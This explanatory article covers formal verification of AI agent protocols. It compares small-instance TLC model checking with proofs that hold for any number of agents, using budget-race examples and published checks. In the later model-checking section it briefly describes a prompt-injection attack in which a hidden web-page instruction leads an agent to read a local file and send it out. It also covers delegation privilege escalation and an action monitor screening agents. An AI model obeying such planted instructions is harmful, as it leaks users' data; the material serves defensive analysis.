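# Verifying agent coordination protocols: small-instance model checking and proof for any number of agents

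## Agent protocols and two ways to check them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next action, such as a database query, a payment or a message to another agent, and ordinary software carries it out. Agents that work together need rules for exchanging messages, taking locks, sharing state and passing on authority. An agent protocol is the set of these rules. It specifies, for example, who may write to a shared file, how much each agent may spend and who may act for whom. A faulty protocol can let two agents overwrite each other's work, or let a group spend more than its owner allowed, even when each agent follows the rules.

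Engineers have two ways to look for such faults in a model of the protocol before any agent runs. In model checking, a computer explores every situation the model can reach with a fixed and usually small number of agents, often between two and seven. In parameterised verification, a person or a program shows that the protocol is correct for any number of agents. Model checking is much easier to apply, but real systems may run thousands of agents, and it is unclear how much engineers can learn about such systems by checking three.

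### What the rules cover

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) uses an automated financial planner as an example. A user asks it to draw up a budget and invest 1,000 dollars. A host agent takes the request from the user and splits it into subtasks for three other agents. A data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent makes the investment. The host assigns the subtasks through the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), Google's standard for how agents find one another and agree on tasks. The transaction agent reaches the bank through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting an agent to outside tools and data.

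Allegrini and colleagues argue that analysts have mostly studied A2A and MCP separately, and that some faults appear only when the two interact. For example, an agent A without access to a sensitive tool could use it indirectly by delegating an innocent-sounding task to agent B, which has the credentials. Or A could delegate a task to B, which delegates it back to A, and so on indefinitely. These faults can occur even when every message is well formed, because the rules in combination permit them.

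Coordination rules don't cover how well the LLM reasons. A planner that picks a bad fund breaks no coordination rule if it stays within its budget and acts after the risk calculation. A model of the protocol therefore usually leaves out the LLM and lets an agent take any step the protocol permits at any moment. This cautious assumption covers both confused agents and agents that an attacker has taken over with a planted instruction. It holds only if every protected action passes through a component that enforces the protocol, a condition called mediation. If the transaction agent can reach the bank by another route, a result about the protocol no longer constrains what happens to the money.

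### Populations with no fixed size

The designer of a traditional distributed database may know that it will run on five machines, but the designer of an agent system rarely knows how many agents it will involve, because agents create work for other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this pattern and proposes a framework for governing it. In the paper's sense, delegating a task also gives the agent that takes it on some authority and some responsibility. An orchestrator, an agent that coordinates others, delegates to a sub-agent, which may delegate again. Sometimes the sub-agent's entire task is to find further agents and assign work to them.

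The result is a chain in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C, or a tree with many such branches. A may have no agreement with C and no way to monitor it, and B may prefer not to reveal its supplier. Delegators also replace agents in the middle of a task, for instance when one stops responding or exceeds its budget. Tomašev and colleagues expect a central register of agents to scale badly and favour open markets where agents bid for tasks. In such a system the number of agents changes from minute to minute, and quite possibly no participant knows how many there are.

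Their framework nonetheless contains rules that have to hold at every hop. One is attenuation, which means that an agent delegating part of its task may pass on only as much of its authority as the subtask needs. Another is revocation, which means that the system should invalidate active permissions along the whole chain at once when an agent's reputation score collapses or a detector flags its behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues also want organisations to verify mathematically, before deployment, that large numbers of individual permission grants together respect the system's safety conditions. This is demanding because individually harmless grants can be unsafe in combination, and their combined effect depends on how many there are.

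Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026 to show outsiders how much AI research is now done by AI and how closely the company oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint (*AI's role in building AI surging?*) and The Indian Express (*Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*). A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

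The 30,000 agents are all on one platform. The number competing for any one lock or drawing on any one budget may be far smaller, but it is unlikely to be exactly three.

### States, steps and runs

Both methods work on a model of the protocol, which has variables such as the status of each subtask, the holder of each lock, the messages in transit, and the money left in an account. A state is the values of all the variables at one moment. A transition is one permitted change from a state to a next state, such as "the planning agent marks the risk calculation as finished". A run starts in an initial state and follows transitions, and a state is reachable if some run leads to it.

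Agents act at the same time, and a model usually represents this by interleaving, which means putting all the agents' steps into a single sequence and allowing every order that keeps each agent's own steps in place. Two agents with two steps each can interleave in 6 ways, and three such agents in 90. In an example from Allegrini and colleagues, a data agent is supposed to confirm that certain data are available before a reporting agent queries the database. If the query comes first, the reporting agent writes its report from incomplete or unverified data. A tester who runs the system sees one order per run and may never see the bad one. At the volume of Anthropic's platform, though, an order that occurred once in a million decisions would occur about a thousand times a month.

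The person who builds the model decides what counts as a single step. A step is atomic if no other agent can act in the middle of it. If the real software reads a balance and then updates it in two steps, but the model treats both as one atomic step, the model omits every order in which another agent acts between the read and the update. The check may then succeed, and the deployed system may still fail.

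A property is a statement about runs that the designer wants to be true, and there are two basic kinds. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. In the financial planner, for example, the transaction agent must never invest before the planning agent has calculated the risk. A finite run is enough to refute a safety property, such as the sequence of steps up to an investment made too early. A run that ends in a violation is called a counterexample. "Safety" is a technical term here, narrower than its everyday sense. It covers any "never" statement, important or trivial, but excludes any harm the designer did not write down.

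A liveness property states that something required eventually happens, for example that every user request eventually gets a response. No finite run can refute this, because the response might still arrive at the next step. A counterexample must be an endless run in which the response never arrives, like the task that circles between A and B. Designers need both safety and liveness properties, because a planner that refuses every request never invests prematurely but also never does what users ask.

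Allegrini and colleagues write 30 properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about runs. Sixteen are for the host agent and 14 are for the life cycle of a subtask. The request property is AG(request → AF response), where AG means "in every reachable state" and AF means "eventually, on every possible continuation". The rule about premature investment is a case of a more general safety property in their list, that the host may start a subtask only once all the subtasks it depends on are complete.

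Many safety properties require that some condition, called an invariant, be true in every reachable state. "At most one agent holds the lock" is an invariant of a correct locking protocol. "No agent holds a permission that its delegator lacked" is an invariant of a system that enforces attenuation and never lets a delegator's own permissions change. Invariants are the easiest kind of property to check by either method because they describe single states rather than whole histories.

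### One instance or every instance

A parameter is a quantity that the protocol leaves open. The number of agents N matters most here, but the length of a message queue, the depth of a delegation chain and the size of a budget are also parameters. Fixing every parameter to a number gives an instance of the protocol. Parameters arise naturally in a design. For example, the framework of Allegrini and colleagues defines the host agent as including a set of agents and a set of outside tools, with no limit on the size of either, and several of its properties apply to every subtask in a plan, however many there are. Somebody has to choose these sizes before a conventional model checker can explore such a model.

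Write M(N) for the model with N agents, the other parameters being held fixed for the moment, and P for the property. M(N) ⊨ P, read "M(N) satisfies P", means that no run of M(N) violates P. If P is an invariant, this amounts to saying that P is true in every reachable state of M(N). The two questions are then:

- Does M(3) ⊨ P?
- Does M(N) ⊨ P for every N ≥ 1?

The 3 stands for any small number. If a property holds for every N, it holds for three agents, so a counterexample with three agents answers both questions. The more common case, in which M(3) passes, is harder because that result does not logically determine whether M(4) passes. A small check can support a claim about large populations only when combined with some further fact about the protocol, such as that its agents are interchangeable or that each one interacts with the rest only through a single shared variable.

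M(N) has a fixed N, whereas agents in a real system join and leave during a run. The modeller can represent this by giving the model N places that start empty and adding transitions by which an agent joins at an empty place or leaves. If a safety property holds in this model for every N, it also holds when the population changes during a run. Any violation would occur in a finite run, in which only some finite number k of agents can have appeared, so M(k) would contain that run. Checking M(3) with the same transitions also covers joining and leaving, but only with at most three agents at a time.

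### A shared budget in three designs

A small spending protocol illustrates both questions. N agents draw on a shared budget capped at C, and each agent has its own spending limit L. Amounts are whole numbers, with 1 ≤ L ≤ C. The amount agent i has spent so far is sᵢ, which starts at 0. The property P is that total spending, the sum of all the sᵢ, never exceeds C. P is a safety property in the form of an invariant.

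In all three designs, an agent can make a payment of size a (at least 1) only if it stays within its own limit, so that sᵢ + a ≤ L. Design A requires nothing else. Designs B and C also keep a shared balance b, which starts at the value C, and in design B each agent has a private copy rᵢ of that balance.

| Design | Step | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pay | sᵢ + a ≤ L | add a to sᵢ |
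| B | read | none | set rᵢ to b |
| B | pay, after a read | sᵢ + a ≤ L and a ≤ rᵢ | set b to rᵢ − a; add a to sᵢ |
| C | pay | sᵢ + a ≤ L and a ≤ b | set b to b − a; add a to sᵢ |

Each row of the table is one atomic step. In design B, a payment uses up the agent's private copy, so the agent must read again before its next payment. Other agents may act between the read and the payment. An agent may also discard its copy without paying.

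All three designs have plausible counterparts in practice. An organisation gets design A when it issues each agent a key with a spending limit and relies on those limits to keep total spending within budget. Design B arises when the agents have one tool for looking up the balance and another for updating it. Design C requires a payment service to do the comparison and the deduction itself, in a single transaction that no other request can interrupt.

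Because L is no larger than C, no agent can break the cap on its own, so any violation of P is a failure of coordination. N, C and L are all parameters. Setting N = 3, C = 10 and L = 3 gives one instance of each design, while the general question covers every N and every permitted C and L. Whether design A keeps to the cap depends on the number of agents. Design B can fail if steps happen in an unlucky order, and design C keeps to the cap for every N.

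To check a property P by search, an engineer needs only the model and P. The search is automatic, and if P fails, it returns a step-by-step counterexample that the engineer can replay. The search covers only one instance, so a pass with N = 3 is a result about three agents. A proof can cover every N in a single argument. It usually relies on an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that implies P. Someone has to find that condition, which is often less obvious than P. When a proof attempt fails, it may also be unclear for some time whether the protocol is wrong or the proposed invariant is too weak.

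## Exhaustive search of a small instance

TLC is a model checker for TLA+, a language in which engineers describe a system's initial states and permitted steps as mathematical formulas. Yu, Manolios and Lamport introduced it in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (1999). Two of them had worked on a proof about a cache coherence protocol, the rules that keep several processors' copies of the same memory consistent. The proof took two person-years and ran to about 6,000 lines, most of them about invariants. The researchers wanted a program that could test a proposed invariant before anyone spent months trying to prove it. The checks of AI agent protocols described below all used TLC.

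### How TLC searches

A TLA+ specification usually leaves its parameters open, so the engineer first has to choose values for them. Yu and colleagues give the example of an imaginary multiprocessor with any number of processors and message queues that can grow without limit. A short additional module and a configuration file make the instance finite by fixing the number of processors at three, setting a numerical constant to 5, and adding a constraint that no queue holds more than three messages. The configuration file also lists the invariants to test.

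TLC keeps two collections: a set of all the states it has found, and a queue of states whose successors it has yet to work out. The search then runs as follows:

1. Generate every initial state, test it against the invariants, and put it in both collections.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue and compute every state that a single permitted step can lead to.
3. Ignore any successor that is already in the set, and test the others against the invariants.
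4. If a successor violates an invariant, stop and report the run that led to it. Otherwise add the successor to the set, with a pointer to the state it came from.
5. If the successor also satisfies the constraint, put it at the back of the queue.
6. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

When the queue is empty, TLC has examined every state it can reach under the constraint. TLC also reports a deadlock if some state has no successor. In design C of the shared budget, this happens when the money runs out. This is an acceptable way for the protocol to end, so the engineer would turn off the deadlock test.

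TLC adds new states to the back of the queue, so it does a breadth-first search, processing all the states one step from the start before any that are two steps away, and so on. The first violation it finds is therefore as close to the start as any violation can be. TLC then follows the pointers back and prints a shortest possible counterexample, which usually makes the fault easier to understand. Yu and colleagues guarantee the shortest run only when a single worker thread does the search. When several threads take states from the queue at once, TLC may find a slightly longer run first.

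To save space, the set holds a 64-bit checksum of each state, called its fingerprint, instead of the state itself. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already seen and never explores it. The risk is usually tiny. A TLC log from June 2026 on cljdoc, a software documentation site, gives a probability of about one in a trillion for a search with 2,810 distinct states. But the expected number of clashes grows with the square of the number of states, reaching about one half at 4.3 billion states if fingerprints behave like random numbers.

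The 1999 version could not test liveness properties, but later versions can.

### The race in design B

In design B an agent reads the shared balance in one step and pays in another. The smallest instance that can go wrong has two agents, a budget of one unit and a limit of one unit per agent (N = 2, C = 1, L = 1). TLC would return a run like this one:

| Step | Action | Balance b | Copy r₁ | Copy r₂ | Spent s₁ | Spent s₂ | Total spent |
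|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | agent 1 reads | 1 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | agent 2 reads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | agent 1 pays 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | agent 2 pays 1 | 0 | none | none | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Agent 2 breaks no rule at step 4, because the rule compares the agent's payment with its private copy of the balance, which is still 1. The payment sets the balance to 0, which it already was, so anyone who checks the balance afterwards will think the agents spent only one unit.

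Twelve states lie within three steps of the start, and the total is at most 1 in all of them. The violation first appears at the fourth step, because both agents have to read and both have to pay. Of the six ways to interleave the two agents' steps, four let both agents read before either pays, and all four end in overspending. In the other two orders, the second agent reads a balance of 0 and cannot pay. These counts don't predict how often real runs would fail, because the bad orders may be very rare if only a few milliseconds separate a read from its payment.

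With the same constants, design C, which has no separate reading step, has just three states: nobody has paid, agent 1 has paid, or agent 2 has paid.

The choice of constants can also keep TLC from detecting the race. With N = 3, C = 10 and L = 3, agents running design B can still read stale balances and overwrite one another's deductions, but TLC reports no violation of the cap, because three limits of 3 add up to only 9. A stronger invariant, that the balance plus the total spent always equals C, exposes the fault with the same constants. If two agents read a balance of 10 and then each pay 1, the balance is 9 and the total spent is 2, so the sum is 11 instead of 10. TLC checks only the properties the engineer lists, so an engineer who lists only the cap would miss this fault.

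### How fast the number of states grows

In design A, each agent has its own spending limit and there is no shared balance. If C = 50, L = 10 and agents spend one unit per step, each agent's spending can be any whole number from 0 to 10, independently of the others. An instance with N agents therefore has 11^N reachable states, which is 1,331 for three agents and 1,771,561 for six. This exponential growth, known as state explosion, is the main obstacle to checking larger instances.

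The base of the exponential depends on how much the model records about each agent. In design B, each agent also has a private copy of the balance, which is either empty or a whole number from 0 to 50. That allows up to 11 × 52 = 572 combinations per agent instead of 11, although many are unreachable.

Symmetry reduction removes some of this growth. If the protocol treats all agents alike, a state in which agent 1 has spent 3 and agent 2 has spent 7 leads to the same futures as the state with the two amounts swapped, except that the agents' names are also swapped. TLC can then explore one of the two states and skip the other. In design A, this leaves (N + 10 choose 10) states, one for each way of assigning amounts to agents when their names are ignored.

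| Agents | All reachable states | States after symmetry reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,331 | 286 |
| 6 | 1,771,561 | 8,008 |
| 20 | about 6.7·10²⁰ | 30,045,015 |
| 100 | about 1.4·10¹⁰⁴ | about 4.7·10¹³ |

The saving makes an otherwise impossible search feasible for 20 agents. The search is still infeasible for 100 agents, even though each agent's state in design A is only one number between 0 and 10.

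Symmetry reduction requires the agents to be interchangeable. If one agent is the orchestrator, symmetry reduction can apply only to the others. If the protocol settles ties in favour of the agent with the lowest identifier, swapping two agents can change what happens next. The engineer declares which agents are interchangeable, and TLC does not check the declaration, so a wrong one can make it skip a state that leads to a violation. Even a correct declaration can make TLC miss violations of liveness properties, so engineers should check those properties without symmetry reduction.

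### What the published checks covered

Several developers of AI agent protocols have published TLC results. *µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) defines a messaging protocol for agents on small devices such as sensors, with four kinds of message (ping, tell, ask and observe). Each message uses some of an agent's memory, bandwidth, computing time and energy. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a format for recording agents' claims so that an auditor can later check each one against its source. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that scores the risk of every action an agent requests and then approves, escalates or denies it. The score can depend on the agent's earlier requests, which the gatekeeper looks up in a ledger.

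Security researchers have used TLC to check protocols they did not design. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) turned the documentation of five protocols, including A2A and MCP, into TLA+ models and tested them against 11 security principles. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with a tool, AgentThread, that also replays TLC's counterexamples against real software where possible.

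| Check | Agents | Other bounds | Distinct states | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µACP (Mallick and Chebolu) | 3 to 7 | message contents left out | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | no counterexample |
| Pramāṇa, three models (Kadaboina) | small sets | 2 claims, 6 log entries | 38,563 in total | no violation |
| Pramāṇa, unfinished run | 2, plus 2 verifiers | 3 claims | over 166 million | no violation before it stopped |
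| Agent Control Protocol, base model (Fernandez) | 2 | 4 capabilities, 3 resources, 5 ledger entries | 8,308,825 (calculated) | no violation |
| Agent Control Protocol, extended model | 1 | 3 capabilities, 2 resources, 7 ledger entries, 7 time units | 3,147,864 | 11 invariants and 4 temporal properties hold |
| Agent Control Protocol, extended model | 2 | 6 ledger entries, 7 time units | 27,648,560 | 11 invariants hold |
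| Agent Control Protocol, unfinished run | 2 | 11 ledger entries, 7 time units | 4,294,930,695 | no violation before it stopped |
| AgentRFC (Zheng and Zhang) | 2 to 3 | 2 capabilities | search stops at a violation | 33 violations in single protocols; 20 of 21 invariants fail for combined protocols |
| AgentThread (Zheng and colleagues) | up to 4 | up to 3 capabilities, 8 messages, 12 operations | search stops at a violation | 35 findings in single protocols; 30 of 43 requirements fail for combined protocols |

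The largest number of agents in the table is seven. Mallick and Chebolu fitted the formula S(n) ≈ 5.2·10⁴ · 1.80ⁿ to their state counts for three to seven agents, so each further agent multiplies the number of states by only 1.8. Symmetry reduction and leaving out message contents both help keep this factor low. The formula gives about 300,000 states for three agents, which is below their reported range of 10⁶ to 10⁷, and 3.2 million for seven. Extended to 20 agents it gives about 6.6 billion states, and to 100 agents about 1.8·10³⁰. These are not precise predictions, since they go far beyond the data, but even with a growth factor of 1.8, no computer could exhaustively search the states of a hundred agents.

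Mallick and Chebolu also fitted a formula to the running time, 0.53 · n^2.68 seconds, and concluded that the search is tractable. The two formulas can't both hold as the number of agents grows. Together they imply that TLC examines about 33,000 states a second with seven agents but about 4 million a second with 20. At the slower rate, 20 agents would take more than two days instead of the 27 minutes the formula gives.

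The results for two invariants, that resource counters never go below zero and that messages keep their required form, hold for the instances checked. Mallick and Chebolu also list eventual message delivery, a liveness property, among their results with symmetry reduction. That result is weaker because symmetry reduction can hide liveness violations.

Kadaboina's total of 38,563 states is the sum of three separate models, the largest of which has 31,617. One model covers the life cycle of a claim, one adds the rules for showing claims to a user, and one has several actors working at once. The models contain two claims, and their log is limited to six entries. A claim that reaches the user leaves three entries (emitted, verified and disclosed), so six are just enough for both claims to reach the user. With three claims, two agents and two verifiers, TLC passed 166 million states and ran out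 of computing resources before finishing. Kadaboina leaves a proof for deployments of any size to later work with TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+.

In Fernandez's base model, the only variable is the ledger. Each request combines one of two agents, one of four capabilities (kinds of action, such as reading or making a financial transaction) and one of three resources, which gives 24 possible entries. A ledger of up to five entries can therefore be in 1 + 24 + 24² + … + 24⁵ = 8,308,825 states. The search was fairly large but could reveal very little. The model computes a risk score from the capability and the resource, approves the request if the score is below 40, and records the score and the decision in the ledger. One invariant, which Fernandez names Safety, requires every approved request to have a score of at most 39. This follows from the approval rule for any number of agents, so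 a reader can verify it without running TLC. Fernandez acknowledges that the invariant he calls central, that requests for the same capability and resource always get the same score, also holds by construction in the base model.

The extended model is a more serious test because an agent's history matters. An agent that makes too many requests triggers a flood rule that denies all further requests, and repeated denials start a cooldown period. Fernandez checked the invariants with two agents and found no case where one agent's behaviour affected decisions about the other. He argues that the results for one agent extend to any number of agents because the model keeps a separate request count for each. That may well be right, but the support comes from the protocol's structure, not the number of states searched.

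Even if it is right, each invariant concerns only one agent, so none limits what a group can do. In a separate experiment, Fernandez found that each of N agents making the same kind of request got exactly two approvals before escalation and denial. The group therefore got 2N approvals, or 2,000 for a thousand agents.

Fernandez's largest run stopped after 10.5 hours because TLC had filled the disk with 584 gigabytes. The search was therefore incomplete, although his abstract describes two-agent safety as verified across the run's 4.29 billion states. An interrupted breadth-first search covers only executions up to some length, so it could miss a violation that takes more steps. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, there is also roughly a two in five chance at this size that TLC skipped at least one state because its fingerprint matched another state's. One skipped state among billions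 is unlikely to hide a fault, so the interruption is the more serious gap. Readers can check whether a search finished by looking in TLC's log for the number of states left on the queue, which is zero in all three of Kadaboina's completed runs.

### Bounds other than the number of agents

A passing run only covers behavior within the model's bounds, and some of these are easy to overlook. An agent protocol may give a shared file a new version number at each write, or let an agent retry after a rejected request. The version number and the retry count can both grow without limit, so the engineer caps them. If the protocol locks an agent out after five failed attempts but the model allows only two retries, the lockout never happens in the model, and every invariant about it passes without being tested.

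How TLC treats a bound depends on how the engineer writes it. If the bound is a constraint, TLC checks the invariants in a state that exceeds it but doesn't explore that state's successors. With queues capped at three messages, TLC still checks states in which a queue holds four, but it misses violations that can be reached only through those states. If the engineer writes the bound into the steps themselves, the model can never exceed it. Fernandez bounds the ledger this way, so the gatekeeper stops accepting requests once the ledger is full.

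This caused a problem in his run with two agents and six ledger entries. The flood rule applies to an agent after four requests. If each agent makes three, the ledger is full, so neither can make another and the flood rule never applies. TLC reported a violation of a liveness property at the end of this run, but ran out of memory before it could print the counterexample. Fernandez concluded that the small ledger caused the violation, not the protocol. The invariants passed in the same run, but no state had both agents over the flood threshold, which takes at least eight requests.

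His remedy is to give the ledger room for more entries than the flood threshold times the number of agents. For two agents he chose 11 entries, and that run filled the disk. A hundred agents with the same threshold would need more than 400 entries. Several other bounds therefore have to grow with the number of agents. An engineer who raises only the number of agents may be checking a model in which the extra agents have no room to do anything.

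The same applies to AgentThread, where Zheng and colleagues allow at most 12 operations in a run. Their model of A2A has four agents, so each averages at most three operations. If each operation is performed by one agent, raising the number of agents to 100 would leave at least 88 idle in every run. Zheng and colleagues also combine protocols only in pairs, because combining three would multiply the number of states and make it harder to tell which connection caused a failure. Their search therefore cannot find a fault that needs three different protocols, however many agents the models contain.

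### Finding a fault and excluding one

These bounds matter much less to someone looking for faults. Zheng and colleagues describe TLC as a generator of counterexamples within bounds, and they run it on each invariant separately so that the first violation doesn't end the search for others. TLC found each violation in less than five minutes. In their model of A2A, one agent delegates a capability to another, and an attacker then passes it on with a wider scope than the receiving agent had. The protocol allows this because the A2A specification sets no limit on what agents may delegate further. In their model of MCP, a session's credential stays valid after the session closes, even without an attacker.

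They argue that larger constants would add symmetric variants of the same runs, and that none of their findings depends on these variants. As a practical example, they cite an attack that the security company Snyk described. An agent reads a web page through one tool server, and a hidden instruction on the page leads it to read a local file through a second server and send the contents out through the first. The attack takes one agent and two servers, so modeling a thousand agents would not have made it easier to find.

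A counterexample shows a fault in the model, which may differ from the software, so Zheng and colleagues replayed runs against the protocols' software kits. MCP requires servers to clean up tool output before passing it on, but all five malicious texts they tried went through the MCP kit unchanged. Nine of ten findings about the behaviour of MCP and A2A also occurred in the software. In the tenth, the layer that carries MCP messages over the web made up for the gap in the protocol. Implementation tests confirmed 12 of all 35 findings in single protocols, and the other 23 concern only the specifications.

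A small counterexample also carries over to larger populations if the extra agents are free to do nothing. In design B with 1,000 agents, the first two can follow the four steps in the table above while the other 998 never read or pay. The total again reaches 2, which exceeds the cap of 1. The two-agent search therefore shows that design B fails with these constants for every N ≥ 2.

Some protocols don't let the extra agents stay idle in this way. Suppose a payment needs the approval of at least half of all agents. With two agents, one agent can approve its own payment alone, and TLC reports this as a fault. With 1,000 agents, the same agent needs 499 others, so the counterexample doesn't carry over. The same difficulty arises in protocols where nothing happens until every agent has reported, and in protocols whose limits depend on N, such as a budget split equally among the agents.

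Finding no violations in a small instance doesn't guarantee that larger instances have none, as Zheng and Zhang note about their models with two or three agents. The violations they did find are valid. In AgentThread, 30 of the 43 requirements for combined protocols failed and 13 passed. The argument that larger constants are unnecessary applies only to the 30 that failed, because one violating run is enough to show a failure. A larger instance might violate any of the 13 that passed.

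When Yu and colleagues built TLC, they thought that the systems they cared about were too large to verify completely by model checking and might contain errors that only formal reasoning could find. They wanted TLC to catch simple design errors and to help with writing proofs. For one specification of how Alpha processors order memory operations, TLC could exhaustively search only a model with two processors that each issue at most one request, but that search still found an error.

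The number of states in a search is a poor guide to how many agents the check covers. Fernandez's largest run found more than 100,000 times as many states as Kadaboina's three models combined, all with two agents. Design A with C = 50 and L = 10 passes the search with three agents in a fraction of a second. TLC examines all 1,331 states and finds a highest total of 30, but none of those states includes a sixth agent.

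## Faults that need many agents

In design A, only the individual limits L keep the group within the cap C. Each agent can spend its full limit whatever the others do, so N agents can spend up to N·L in total. They can therefore exceed the cap exactly when N·L is greater than C. With C = 50 and L = 10, five agents can spend at most 50, so every check with up to five agents passes. Six agents can exceed the cap in six payments if each can pay any amount up to its limit in one step. For example, five agents pay 10 each and the sixth pays 1, for a total of 51.

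The search with five agents visits all 161,051 reachable states, and TLC's report gives no indication that adding one more agent would change the result. In general, the smallest number of agents that can exceed the budget is C/L, rounded down, plus one. An organisation with a budget of 5,000 and a limit of 10 per agent stays within its budget with 500 agents but can exceed it with 501. TLC could never search the 501-agent instance, because about 3·10²⁰ states remain even after symmetry reduction.

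### Scaling the constants with the population

Three agents are enough to expose the fault if the engineer sets C = 2 and L = 1. Each agent spends 1, so the total is 3, which exceeds the cap of 2. If the engineer instead copies the real budget and limits into a three-agent model, the agents cannot reach the cap. The constants have to shrink along with the number of agents, so that the few agents in the model can together exceed every limit the protocol should enforce.

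Shrinking the constants can hide other faults, though. With L = 1 an agent can pay only once, so the model excludes any fault in which the same agent pays twice. Checking every small combination of constants is safer than picking one. Three agents running design A break the cap in eight of the ten whole-number combinations with 1 ≤ L ≤ C ≤ 4. The exceptions are C = 3 and C = 4, both with L = 1.

Fernandez's gatekeeper allows two approvals per agent, so it behaves like design A. If an organisation limited one kind of request to 100 approvals in total, 50 agents would stay within the limit, but 51 could exceed it.

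Sometimes the number of agents needed to expose a fault depends on a constant in the property. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network of smoke detectors that should agree on at most two of them to report a fire. A model with only two detectors can't violate this rule, even if the protocol is faulty.

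In all these cases, the engineer can use numbers written in the protocol or the property to work out how many agents to check. Other protocols contain no such number, but they can still have faults that appear only with many agents.

### No general bound on the number of agents

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that parameterised verification is undecidable in general. This means that no algorithm can determine in finite time, for every protocol and property, whether the property holds for every number of agents N, even though each single instance has finitely many states and a model checker could, in principle, search it completely.

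Parameterised verification remains undecidable even when all the agents are identical and very simple. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, a survey by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, credits Suzuki with showing this for rings of identical agents, each with a fixed, finite set of states. The agents communicate only by passing a token in one direction, and the token can carry one of several values.

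The proof builds on the halting problem. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. It has a finite set of internal states and a tape divided into cells, and it reads and writes one cell at a time. Turing machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it ever halts. The proof turns a given Turing machine into a protocol for a ring of agents:

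1. Each agent stores the symbol in one cell of the tape, and one agent also records the machine's internal state.
2. The token carries information from neighbour to neighbour, so the agents can carry out the machine's steps one after another.
3. If the machine needs more cells than there are agents, the simulation stops and nothing else happens.
4. If the machine halts, an agent enters a special state called "halted". The property P is that no agent ever enters this state.

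A ring of N agents has a tape of N cells. If the machine runs forever, P holds in rings of every size. If the machine halts after using k cells, P holds in every ring with fewer than k agents and fails in every ring with k or more. An algorithm that could decide whether P holds for every N would therefore decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

Many later proofs replace the tape with two counters, which are enough to imitate any Turing machine. A program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero. Bloem and colleagues explain that n + 1 agents can imitate n steps of such a program. One agent acts as the controller, and the other n together store the two numbers, neither of which can exceed n after n steps. The agents need to communicate very little to do this. Namjoshi (1998), in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, showed that verifying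 rings remains undecidable even when the token carries only a single bit. If the token carries no information, checking a few small rings is enough to verify many important properties.

The same construction shows that no computable formula can give, for every protocol, a number B such that any fault would appear with at most B agents. If one could, a computer could calculate B, check every instance up to that size, and so decide whether the protocol is correct for every N, which is impossible. However fast a computable formula grows with the length of the protocol, some protocol is correct at every size up to the formula's value and fails at a larger one.

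### What the theorem leaves open

Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all protocols, but we can still prove a particular protocol correct. In design C, for example, each payment takes from the balance exactly what it adds to total spending, and an agent can never pay more than the balance holds, so the total can't exceed C however many agents there are.

The theorem also does not prevent a computer from finding faults. Given unlimited time and memory, a program that checks one agent, then two, then three, and so on would find any violation of an invariant that occurs at some size. If the protocol is correct, however, the program never stops, and no general method can determine when it has checked enough. Jaber and colleagues point out that for any single protocol and safety property, there is some number of agents beyond which further checking adds nothing. That number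 is k if the protocol first fails at k agents and 1 if it never fails, but knowing this does not provide a way to find it.

Namjoshi wrote that engineers usually checked a few instances of a protocol, a practice he thought had all the disadvantages of testing. He looked instead for restricted kinds of protocol for which an algorithm can decide correctness at every size. According to Jaber and colleagues, researchers have since had to choose between methods that accept a wide range of protocols but may never give an answer and methods that always give an answer but impose careful restrictions that often exclude practical protocols.

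### Late faults in decidable classes

A class of protocols is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every protocol in it. Even in such a class, a fault may appear only with many agents. Jaber and colleagues demonstrate this with a small protocol in which all agents start in the same state. The first step makes one agent the coordinator and the rest workers. The coordinator cycles through three phases and the workers through five. In each round, one worker drops out for good and every other agent moves on by one phase. The fault can occur only when the coordinator and the remaining workers are in their last phases at the same time.

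The coordinator is in its last phase after 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 rounds, and the workers are in theirs after 4, 9 and 14. They are first in their last phases together after 14 rounds, when 14 workers have dropped out. The fault also needs the coordinator and one remaining worker, so it needs at least 16 agents. With 15 agents, the last worker drops out in the fourteenth round, so the fault never happens. The number 16 appears nowhere in the protocol, and each agent has only 11 possible states.

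If the cycles have p₁ and p₂ phases, and these numbers have no common factor, the fault needs p₁·p₂ + 1 agents. Cycles of 7 and 11 phases need 78. With more cycles, the number of agents needed grows much faster. Five cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 phases have only 28 phases in total, but they first reach their last phases together after 2,309 rounds. If each round uses up one worker, the fault needs more than 2,300 agents.

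A model checker could handle 16 agents in a model this simple, but realistic models are larger. Jaber and colleagues also ran a model checker on seven applications, including a lock service and a landing protocol for small aircraft. Every search with more than nine agents exceeded the 30-minute time limit, so a fault that needed 16 agents could not have been found within that limit. Jaber and colleagues could show that checking five or fewer agents was enough for these applications, but that conclusion came from the structure of the protocols rather than from the searches.

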